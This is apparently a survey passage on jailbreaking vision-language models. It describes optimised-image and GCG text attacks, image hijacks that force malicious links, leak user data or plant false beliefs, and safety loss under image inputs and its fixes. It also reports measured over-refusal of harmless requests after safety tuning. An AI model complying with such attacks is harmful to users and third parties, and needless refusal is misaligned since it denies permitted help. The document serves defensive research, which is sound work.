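*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applied denoised smoothing to CLIP, the image-text model whose image encoder LLaVA uses. CLIP chose from a fixed list of labels, so the usual vote still worked. A model that writes free text has no such list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token answers, and two noisy copies of a picture will rarely produce exactly the same one.

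Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore used a second language model to judge each answer as harmful or harmless, and counted these verdicts as votes. They tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests from a published image attack, adding noise to the picture but leaving the text unchanged. In one of the four cases they plotted, the model gave mostly harmful answers under the noise, so there was no harmless verdict to certify. A certificate from 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds on four processors. With 100 copies it took 2.8 seconds, but the certified radius was about 60 per cent as large.

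Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time. But the proof assumes that the judge is as likely to mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one as the reverse. If it always recognises harmless answers but misses 30 per cent of harmful ones, it could label half of the answers harmless at the edge of the certified radius when only 29 per cent are.

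A majority is also too weak a standard for harmful text. If 51 per cent of the answers are harmless, a chatbot that replies to a single noisy copy will still produce harmful text almost half the time. Suppose a developer wants harmful answers to stay below 1 per cent under attack. By the formula for the shifted cloud, the radius falls to

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − 2.33),

which is zero in the example with p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 would require harmful answers on fewer than about eight noisy copies in a million.

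These guarantees also cover only changes within a set budget, but someone who jailbreaks a model in private can exceed that budget and can also rewrite the request. Guarantees for text are weaker still. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, has a guarantee that assumes every jailbreak fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change.

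In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified a safety filter against simultaneous changes to text and image. Separate certificates for the two inputs would not be enough, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. They tested the filter LLaVA-Guard on memes whose picture and caption it classified as safe separately but unsafe together. They certified 38 per cent of the cases against an attacker who can append three tokens and change the image by an ℓ2 length of 0.5, but almost none when the attacker can append five tokens. The full calculation used 10,000 noisy samples and took about 500 seconds per input.

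These figures depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter flags an input if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict under noise is above 0.0046 per cent, whereas an ordinary vote requires more than half. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that threshold would raise the image radius from 1.16 to about 3.1. But the filter also flags a harmless input if it misjudges more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 as unsafe. If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified budget drops to a third of a token. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the filter's decision.

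## 2023: optimised images that jailbreak language models

In 2023 several groups used the gradient attacks that had defeated image classifiers against vision-language models. They optimised images that made safety-trained models produce harmful text, at a time when automated text attacks on such models mostly failed. A much better text attack appeared within weeks, so language models could be attacked through either input. The remaining task was to measure how much easier an image makes the attack.

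### Small steps and whole swaps

Both kinds of attack search for an input that makes a chosen answer more likely. With an image, the attacker can use PGD, just as they would against a classifier. The gradient is accurate only close to the current image, but the attacker can take steps small enough to stay within that range.

With text, the attacker can only swap whole tokens, and the new token's vector may be far from the old one. An invented example shows why the gradient then misleads. Let t run from 0 at one token's vector to 1 at another's, and suppose that the loss changes along the way by

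−t + 2t².

The slope at the start is −1, so the swap should lower the loss by 1, but it raises the loss by 1 instead. The loss is lowest at t = 0.25, where there is no token. If the attacker could stop at t = 0.01, as they can when changing a pixel, the loss would fall by 0.0098, close to the 0.01 expected from the slope.

Text attacks therefore use the gradient only as a rough guide. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them to measure their actual effect.

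*ADAPT* (2026), a study of searches for text that activates a chosen feature inside a language model, tested how well the gradient predicts which token swaps will help. The helpful swaps that GCG found were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a better rank hardly made a swap more likely to help. But when the candidates came from a method that ignores the gradient, the best-ranked tokens accounted for more than their share of the improvements, though many helpful swaps still had ordinary ranks.

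### How much room the attacker has

A picture also gives the attacker far more to change. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry

30 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 449 bits.

At the usual budget of 8/255, a pixel value has up to 17 permitted levels. A colour picture of 336 × 336 pixels, the size that LLaVA cuts into 576 patches, therefore carries up to

336 × 336 × 3 × log₂(17) ≈ 1.38 million bits,

about 3,000 times as much. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, make a similar comparison with no budget. In a model that turns a 224 × 224 picture into 32 vectors, the attacker can choose among about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ pictures. A text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10¹²⁸.

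The number of possible inputs does not by itself determine which search is easier. Even 449 bits allow about 10¹³⁵ different texts, too many to try one by one, so both the text attacker and the image attacker need a guide to which inputs work. A prompt of about 92,500 tokens would carry as many bits as the picture, but its attacker would still have to find the right token swaps using a gradient that predicts their effects poorly.

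*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) partly separated the two effects. Fort tried to force a small language model with 70 million weights to continue with an arbitrary sequence of tokens, either by replacing input tokens or by changing the vectors that represent them. Changing one token's vector let him dictate about 24 tokens of output, whereas he had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate each output token.

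The vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control. It also carries about 525 times as many bits, since it consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, while a token chosen from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries just under 16 bits. Per bit, the tokens gave about 2.6 times as much control as the vector, so the attacker's advantage in this experiment came from the vector's larger number of bits. The figures come from one very small model, though, and Fort doubts that the model uses all 16 bits of each number.

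Fort's token search tried every token in the vocabulary at every position. Forcing a single output token half the time took about 12 replaced tokens, or some 600,000 trials, whereas the attack on the vectors took at most 300 gradient steps. A shortlist like GCG's would have reduced the number of token trials. An attacker using an image also has less freedom than Fort had when changing the vectors directly, because the image can only produce vectors that the encoder and projection can output.

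Stored pictures are discrete too, since each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. But these values are ordered and close together, so an attacker can treat them as continuous during the search and round at the end. Rounding moves no value by more than half a step. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) rounded their finished pictures, and most still worked at budgets of 4/255 and above. Tokens have no comparable order, and rounding an arbitrary vector to the nearest token can change it a lot.

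### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues first tested text attacks on safety-trained models. They let two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, each choose up to 30 tokens in a user's message to make the model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation. The attacker could not edit the earlier conversation or the markers that a chat program puts around each message. Earlier work had often made the task easier by letting the attacker control the text immediately before the answer.

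They tested three models: GPT-2, which is neither a chatbot nor safety-trained; a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse; and Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot whose further training also discouraged toxic answers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the attacker's tokens placed before or after the user's question.

| Model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
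|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Vicuna looks safe in this table, and the 8 per cent includes some doubtful successes. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help.

Carlini and colleagues doubted this because they had seen many weak tests of image defences. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to show otherwise. To find out which, they built a set of test problems with known solutions. For example, a language model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if a square bracket opens just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. They found such rare continuations by brute force, trying up to a million short token sequences in front of each passage from Wikipedia. Then they tested whether the attacks could find any input that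 produced the same continuation.

ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these problems and GBDA 3.1 per cent. Even with ten times as many tokens as the problem required, they solved only 30.6 and 9.5 per cent. The test used harmless continuations and GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. But GPT-2 is the easiest of the three models to attack. If an attack misses most solutions on GPT-2, its failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that no solutions exist for Vicuna.

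### Pictures that worked every time

Carlini and colleagues then used PGD to attack three open vision-language models: LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. They started from pictures of random noise and set no effective limit on the change. The attack always made all three models produce the chosen toxic text. The table shows how much the pictures changed. Its last column converts the ℓ2 length of the change into a typical change per pixel value, assuming pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

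| Model | Success | Average ℓ2 change | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 | 2.6/255 |
| MiniGPT-4, trained with human feedback | 100% | 2.71 | 1.8/255 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 | 1.7/255 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 | 0.6/255 |

The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, although the averages it reports differ by a factor of only about 3 to 4.5. The cause of the difference is unknown. All three models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, so details of the design evidently matter.

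MiniGPT-4 adds image inputs to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The text attacks succeeded against Vicuna at most 8 per cent of the time, while the image attack on MiniGPT-4 always succeeded. The same language model could therefore be made to write toxic text even where the text attacks had failed. From this, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also break safety-trained models. They could not be sure, because an image can produce vectors that match no token, and the harmful behaviour might have been reachable only through those vectors.

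The pictures could also make a model answer requests it normally refused, including one for advice on getting away with a murder. The advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited ability rather than any remaining caution.

### One picture for many requests

Qi and colleagues looked for a single picture that would weaken a model's refusals in general, so that an attacker would not have to repeat the search for every request. They optimised the picture to make a few dozen hateful sentences more probable, then showed it to the model together with requests they had not used in the search. The idea came from prompt tuning, in which engineers get a model to do a new task by adjusting its input instead of its weights, often about as well as if they had retrained it. Qi and colleagues treated producing harmful text as the new task.

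They tested MiniGPT-4 on 40 harmful requests and checked ten answers to each by hand. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful. The last category covers hostility towards the human race.

| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
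| Optimised picture, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised picture, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The hateful sentences used to optimise the picture contained no disinformation or instructions for violence, yet the picture made the model produce both much more often. It had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, not just to repeat a few sentences. But MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak to begin with. Even with an ordinary picture, it gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in two categories.

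LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, a language model with much stronger safety training, is harder to jailbreak. Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Adding an optimised image raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2 to 52.3 per cent, compared with a rise from 34.8 to 67.2 per cent for MiniGPT-4.

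The last row of the table shows a text attack with the same objective and as many tokens as the picture has vectors. It took about 12 times as much computation as the picture attack, and its loss stayed higher than that of even the picture limited to 16/255. On violence and crime, it did worse than no attack. Qi and colleagues warn that this gap isn't guaranteed and that better methods of searching for text could narrow it.

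### Exact control over the answer

Weakened refusals are only one of the things an attacker might want. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that can read private data and send e-mail, and optimised pictures for four goals:

- The model gives the same fixed message, such as a link to a malicious website, whatever the user asks.
- It copies the user's text into a command that would e-mail it to the attacker.
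- It answers harmful requests.
- It treats a false statement as true.

They optimised each picture over many user messages so that it would also work with new messages. For the first two goals, they counted only an exact match with the required message or command as a success. The model was LLaVA with Llama 2 Chat, and the text attack was GCG.

| Input | Fixed message | Leaked text | Harmful request |
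|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Optimised picture, 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Optimised picture, 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Optimised picture, 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Optimised picture, 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Optimised picture, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Optimised text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

For harmful requests, the best image attacks scored only ten points higher than the text attack. With 100 test requests, that is little more than two standard errors. The gap is much wider when the attack must make the model produce an exact output. Strict scoring explains part of this gap, because most answers under the text attack contained the fixed message but added a few stray tokens. On the harder task of leaking the user's text, the text attack's answers were much further from the required command.

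Bailey and colleagues may also have given the text attack too few tokens. They allowed it 32, which they describe as the number of vectors LLaVA makes from a picture, but other accounts of LLaVA give that number as 576.

They chose the false statement that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded how a written instruction to believe this changed the model's output probabilities, then optimised a picture to have the same effect. With no limit on changes to the picture, the model's answers to 17 of 20 test questions fitted the new location. It named the Tiber as the river beside the tower, so the picture had done more than make it repeat one sentence. This goal needed much larger changes than the others. The success rate was 40 per cent with a limit of 32/255 and 5 per cent with a limit of 8/255.

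### When the change may be visible

A user who jailbreaks a model in private doesn't need to keep the changes to a picture small, but attackers gained surprisingly little from larger changes in the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues and by Bailey's team. In two of Qi's four categories, the picture with a budget of 32/255 did better than the one with no limit. In Bailey's test on harmful requests, removing the limit reduced the success rate from 92 to 64 per cent. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the search had fitted its target too closely, so that the model gave the opening the attacker had optimised for and then failed to answer the request. None of these models had a defence against altered pictures, and small changes were already enough. Larger changes would matter more against a model that withstood small ones.

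A third party who controls only part of a web page may be able to alter only part of the screenshot that an assistant reads. Bailey and colleagues found that a patch of 60 × 60 pixels in a fixed place, covering 7 per cent of the picture, produced the fixed message 95 per cent of the time but leaked the user's text only 4 per cent of the time. If the attacker did not know where the patch would appear, the patch had to cover about half of the picture to produce the fixed message reliably.

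### Better text attacks

A month after Carlini and colleagues published their conjecture, Zou and colleagues, including Carlini, showed that it was right. Their method, GCG, closely resembles an older one, AutoPrompt, but at each step it tests swaps at all positions in the text instead of at a single chosen position. The table compares the two on safety-trained models. For the last row, each method had to find one piece of text that would work with 100 requests not used in the search.

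| Task | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2 Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama 2 Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Answer one harmful request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Answer 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GBDA, one of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues used, succeeded in at most 6 per cent of cases on these tasks. A modest change to the search therefore made a large difference on Llama 2 Chat, and the earlier failures were due more to weak attacks than to robust models.

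The search explains only part of the rise from 8 per cent on Vicuna to 99 per cent, because the tasks also differ. Zou and colleagues tried to make the model answer a harmful request already in the prompt, while Carlini and colleagues tried to make it produce a toxic phrase in a harmless conversation.

Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt as their text attack, which GCG soon surpassed, so part of the gap they measured between image and text attacks came from using a weaker text method. Bailey's images were only modestly more successful than GCG on harmful requests.

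Image attacks need less computation than text attacks and succeed more reliably. Each step of an image attack computes one gradient, which shows how to adjust every pixel value, while GCG has to run the model on hundreds of candidates to replace a single token. The results for text also depended heavily on the model and the task, whereas Carlini's images succeeded on every model tested. Removing image inputs would still leave a model open to jailbreaks by optimised text, and GCG's texts also worked on several commercial chatbots that the attackers could not inspect.

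### Pictures converted into tokens

The advantage of a continuous input might disappear if the model converted pictures into tokens before reading them, as Meta's Chameleon does. An encoder turns the picture into 1,024 vectors, and the model replaces each with the closest entry from a fixed list. The language model reads these entries as tokens, much as it reads words. If each position can hold any of 16,384 tokens, the picture carries at most 14,336 bits, which is 32 times as much as the 30 text tokens in the earlier example but only about 1 per cent as much as the LLaVA picture.

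Replacing a vector with the closest entry has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues had overcome the same problem when they broke several classifier defences, and Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used the same remedy in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They trained a small network to imitate the replacement smoothly and computed the gradient through it. On 80 harmful requests, the resulting images jailbroke Chameleon 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for GCG and 2.5 per cent without an attack.

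They estimate that GCG needed about 2.65 times as much computation as the image attack, although they had not tuned either method for speed. Both attacks needed around 100 steps, but the image attack took one forward and one backward pass per step, while GCG had to test its many candidates.

The images' lead over text was only six requests out of 80, and Rando and colleagues measured it with a smooth imitation of the conversion into tokens still inside the model. An attacker outside the laboratory would face the real conversion. With that restored, the best images' success rate fell to 47.5 per cent, well below GCG's, and a second version of the attack fell from 70 per cent to zero.

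Text was therefore the stronger attack in this experiment on the model as users would encounter it. Converting images into tokens removed the attacker's usual advantage, but a model that fails on 47.5 per cent of requests is not safe. That figure comes from the first gradient attack on this kind of model, and later attacks will probably do better, as they did against image defences that relied on missing gradients. It is also uncertain how well Chameleon represents other models, because it often refused harmless requests and was the only open model of its type at the time.

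### Sound and video

Qi and colleagues conjecture that similar attacks exist for other continuous inputs, including sound, laser scans and depth maps, but they tested only pictures. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect each added type of input to bring new weaknesses. The argument about search also applies to sound and video. One second of sound, recorded as 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, holds 256,000 bits, and an attacker can adjust every sample in small steps. A video contains many pictures to alter. But Chameleon shows that how a model converts its input can matter as much as the amount of input, so success rates for pictures are a poor guide to those for sound or video.

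## 2023 to 2026: safety training that does not carry over from text to pictures

Attackers can also jailbreak a vision-language model with pictures they haven't optimised, so they don't need its weights or gradients. The model may refuse a harmful request in text but comply when the same text comes with a picture, or when a picture supplies part of the request.

### The effect of a blank picture

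The language model inside a VLM usually learned its refusals from text, so they depend on patterns in the vectors that text produces. Its original safety training included no examples of the vectors that a picture adds.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect with 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer. They also tested the questions with a blank picture, with a written caption, and alone. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

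| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Question and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Question and blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Question and original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

A blank picture has no content, so content cannot explain the jump. The effect was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts collected mostly from the Internet. With those prompts, a blank picture raised the 7B model's rate from 12.7 to 23.9 per cent.

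Liu's team then looked at the vector that the model's top layer holds for the last input token, just before the answer begins. Inputs with a picture formed one group and inputs without a picture another, even when the picture was blank or noisy. To undo the shift, they replaced each vector h with

h + α(h_text − h_blank),

where h_text is the vector for the question alone, h_blank is the vector for the question with a meaningless picture, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets estimates the effect of having any picture at all. Applying this kind of correction throughout the network cut the 7B model's unsafe answers from 61.5 to about 3 per cent without retraining, and cost about two points on each of two tests of general ability.

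The result is good evidence that the shift matters, but the correction may do more than remove the shift. The model tends to refuse the question without a picture and answer it with one, so the difference between the two vectors may also encode refusal.

### The modality gap

Researchers call the separation between image and text vectors the modality gap. *VLM-Guard* (2025) argues that this gap blurs the original language model's clear distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the problem to a poor match between image and text in the layers where the refusal mechanism becomes active.

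If the gap causes unsafe answers, models with a larger gap should give more of them. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) compared the statistics of the two kinds of vector in every layer and found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers. They describe their sample as five models, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five.

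Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the gap. Yang's team added a penalty to the first stage of LLaVA's training, which adjusts only the projection. The penalty equalled the average squared distance between the image vectors and the vectors of the caption's words. The gap shrank and stayed smaller through later training, and the rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3 per cent. The team used no safety data, so the improvement had to come from refusals the language model had already learned.

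### Refusals lost while learning to see

The later stage of training, which also adjusts the language model's weights, can weaken its refusals even when the user sends no picture. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text to language models before and after this training. In one test, Vicuna 7B complied with 9.5 per cent of the unsafe questions, while LLaVA, the vision model built from it, complied with 26.5 per cent. In another, Llama 2 Chat complied with none of the harmful instructions, while its vision version, MiniGPT-v2, complied with 19 per cent. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may have been harmless.

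Some of the damage came from harmful material in the training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples, but retraining without them only lowered the rate from 26.5 to 22.5 per cent. For the 13B model, the rate fell from 10.0 to 6.5 per cent, close to the original Vicuna's 5.5.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 Chat on pictures after removing every training example whose text or image a classifier flagged as unsafe. The model's rate of harmful answers still rose from 6.5 to 26.2 per cent on one collection of harmful text requests and from 10.9 to 58.1 per cent on another. On benchmarks with pictures, the rate averaged 96.2 per cent.

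The model's general ability with text hardly changed, so the training had not simply damaged it. Its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), also fell, from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent. The training had evidently made the model more likely to answer in general, whether or not a request was harmful.

### Meaning split between words and picture

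Both causes can make a model answer an openly harmful request. A request can also resemble the memes that Delattre and colleagues used, in which the words and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together.

Suppose a book club's assistant must not reveal the ending of the novel the club is reading. A member sends a photograph of the cover and writes, "What happens to her at the end?" A text-only filter would allow the question because "her" could refer to a woman in any film or news story. An image-only filter would allow the photograph because members may send book covers. Stricter filters would not solve the problem, because the text filter would have to block the same question about every film, and the image filter would have to block the cover even when a member only wants to know who wrote the book.

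A model that receives both inputs has all the information, but it has to combine them and recognise the result as something to refuse. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) examined the inner layers of open models given pictures that only implied a forbidden object. They could detect the object there, but the signal associated with refusal was much weaker than for openly harmful pictures. They suggest that the model may work out the full meaning too late for its refusal mechanism to respond, but call this evidence preliminary.

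*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,241 question-and-picture pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the harm depends on the picture. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted both refusals and suitable warnings as safe. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered safely 6.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o itself 21.4 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8 per cent. Two image filters flagged none of the pictures, but such filters mainly look for sexual content, and many of the pairs concern violence, drugs or fraud.

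Hu's team also replaced the pictures in 200 pairs with written captions. Safe answers rose from 16.0 to 22.5 per cent for one VLM and fell from 17.0 to 11.5 per cent for another. Two ordinary language models, given the captions and questions as text, answered safely only 22.0 and 33.5 per cent of the time. Captions removed most of the problem in Liu's experiment because the questions there were openly harmful, and the model only had to refuse them as it would in a text conversation. When the harmful meaning is split between the caption and the question, models often fail even though everything is in words. The modality gap therefore cannot fully explain these failures, and closing it would probably not be enough to prevent them.

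### Whether text-only training is enough

Collecting harmful pictures with suitable answers is expensive, and developers would have to do it again for sound and video. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) proposed training on text alone. They reasoned that every input ends up in the language model, so a model that has learned not to write harmful text should refuse harmful requests in any form.

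They used a method called unlearning, which adjusts the language model's weights with three aims:

- Make harmful answers to harmful requests less probable.
- Make polite refusals of the same requests more probable.
- Keep answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

Unlearning with text alone cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of harmful answers from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one set of attacks that combine pictures and text, and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another. Unlearning with image-text pairs took about six times as much computing time and lowered the rates only to 28.5 and 21.0 per cent.

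However, the comparison was uneven because the image-text version of unlearning used only FigStep, a small collection of harmful requests written as text inside pictures. When Chakraborty's team used ordinary fine-tuning on a broader image-text collection, the rates fell to 7.9 and 6.8 per cent, much closer to the text-only result. They concluded that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including pictures.

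Other groups found that ordinary safety training on text hardly helped with pictures. The table gives the share of unsafe answers before safety training, after training on text, and after training on image-text pairs.

| Test | Model | Before | Text only | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (Zong and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Three picture benchmarks (Lee and colleagues) | Tulu 2 with image inputs | 95.4% | 90.8% | 14.0% |
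| JailbreakV (Hu and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.9% | 4.3% | 18.1% |
| VLSBench (Hu and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.4% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| VLSBench (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.2% | 32.6% | 21.6% |

Text-only training did best on JailbreakV, which is also one of the two tests that Chakraborty's team used. Hu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to questions whose text already reveals the harmful content. They had a safety classifier judge four older benchmarks, including JailbreakV, with and without the pictures. In each benchmark, nearly every question that the classifier judged harmful with its picture was also judged harmful from the text alone. A model can therefore pass such a test by refusing harmful text without considering the picture.

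Their explanation fits most of the table, since text-only training did poorly when the harmful content was in the picture. But on VLSBench, Qwen2-VL gained 54 points from text-only training, compared with 65 from image-text training. Refusals learned from text can therefore carry over to pictures in some models, so the LLaVA result should not be generalized to all of them.

Unlearning may also be hard to control. Chakraborty's team reported that their model answered ordinary questions about pictures as accurately after unlearning as before. But when Hu's team applied the method, the model refused or otherwise answered safely almost every time on the older benchmarks and scored zero on two tests of general ability because it kept repeating itself.

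### Safety tuning with pictures, and over-refusal

The FigStep result in the table comes from VLGuard, a training set that Zong's team built from 2,000 pictures, about half of them harmful. Each harmless picture appears with one acceptable instruction and one that the model should refuse, so the model cannot learn to decide from the picture alone. The team mixed these examples with 5,000 ordinary ones and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for less than an hour on two processors. This stopped FigStep and reduced compliance with harmful instructions about harmless pictures from 87.5 to 0.9 per cent. When they left out all the examples about privacy, the model still learned to refuse harmful pictures involving privacy.

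Training on VLGuard's image-text data nearly eliminated failures on VLGuard's own test pictures and on FigStep, but it left LLaVA unsafe on 78.7 per cent of VLSBench, where the meaning is split between picture and text. Lee's team found the same pattern within one model. After they mixed VLGuard into its training on pictures, the model gave harmful answers on 0.4 per cent of one benchmark and none of FigStep, but on 39.5 per cent of SIUO, whose pictures and questions are each harmless on their own.

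In one of Hu's tests, a short safety instruction did better than training. Adding it to the input raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's share of safe answers to 44.5 per cent on 500 VLSBench pairs, while the best of the trained versions reached 35.5 per cent on the whole benchmark. The model could evidently notice some of the dangers when told to look for them.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on most of the tests above. When Zong's team trained LLaVA only on VLGuard, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions it answered fell from 91.2 to 41.6 per cent. When they added the 5,000 ordinary examples, the share was 80.8 per cent, higher than the 74.0 per cent Vicuna had answered before it was adapted to accept images. Ordinary text examples worked equally well.

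Lee's team compared two ways of using VLGuard with Llama 2 Chat and measured over-refusal on the same questions.

| Training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, pictures | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only, no safety training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Mixing the examples in fixed the answers to pictures but barely improved the answers to text. Adding them afterwards fixed both, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. The second method also reduced the average score on three tests of visual ability from 64.3 to 42.3 per cent. Nearly all of that drop came from one test, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The image-text training in the table for Tulu 2 raised refusals of harmless questions from 14.4 to 42.0 per cent,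 while text-only training raised them to 18.8.

Lee's team concluded that learning about pictures and learning to refuse change a model's weights in different directions. So they trained one model for safety and another for visual ability, then merged the weights. They report that the merged model kept much of both.

### Pictures against words on newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024. Azulay and colleagues tested six newer models, including commercial ones, with harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench. They tried four ways of conveying a request through pictures: a code, two kinds of substitution, and riddles. They compared each with a text version, using the same one for both kinds of substitution.

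They counted a request as successful if any of up to five attempts worked. Three language models graded every answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Each answer received the majority grade, or the lowest grade if there was a tie, and only full compliance counted as a success. The three judges agreed completely on 84.3 per cent of the answers. Two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models tested, so they graded some of their own answers.

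| Model | Code: text | Code: picture | Substitution: text | Substitution: objects in a picture | Substitution: writing in a picture | Riddle: text | Riddle: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 45.6% | 48.6% | – | 6.3% |
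| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 39.0% | 41.1% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 51.5% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

In the best-known result, the coded picture had a success rate of 40.9 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5, against 10.7 per cent for the coded text. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1 and 4.4 per cent, so the picture was between three and four times as successful in both cases.

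Haiku's result is not typical. Attacks worked better in pictures than in text in 11 of the 23 comparisons. The code worked no better in pictures on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3-VL-235B, and riddles worked worse in pictures on every model where the two were compared. The substitutions worked much better in pictures on Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse on Gemini 3 Flash. Safety with text therefore seems to be a poor guide to safety with pictures, and the difference can go in either direction. This claim is narrower than that of Azulay's team, who describe the gap as systematic, but it fits their figures better.

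The models misunderstood picture riddles more often than text riddles, so some of these attacks may have failed because the model couldn't work out the request, not because it recognised the danger. Better vision could make such attacks more successful unless safety training also improves.

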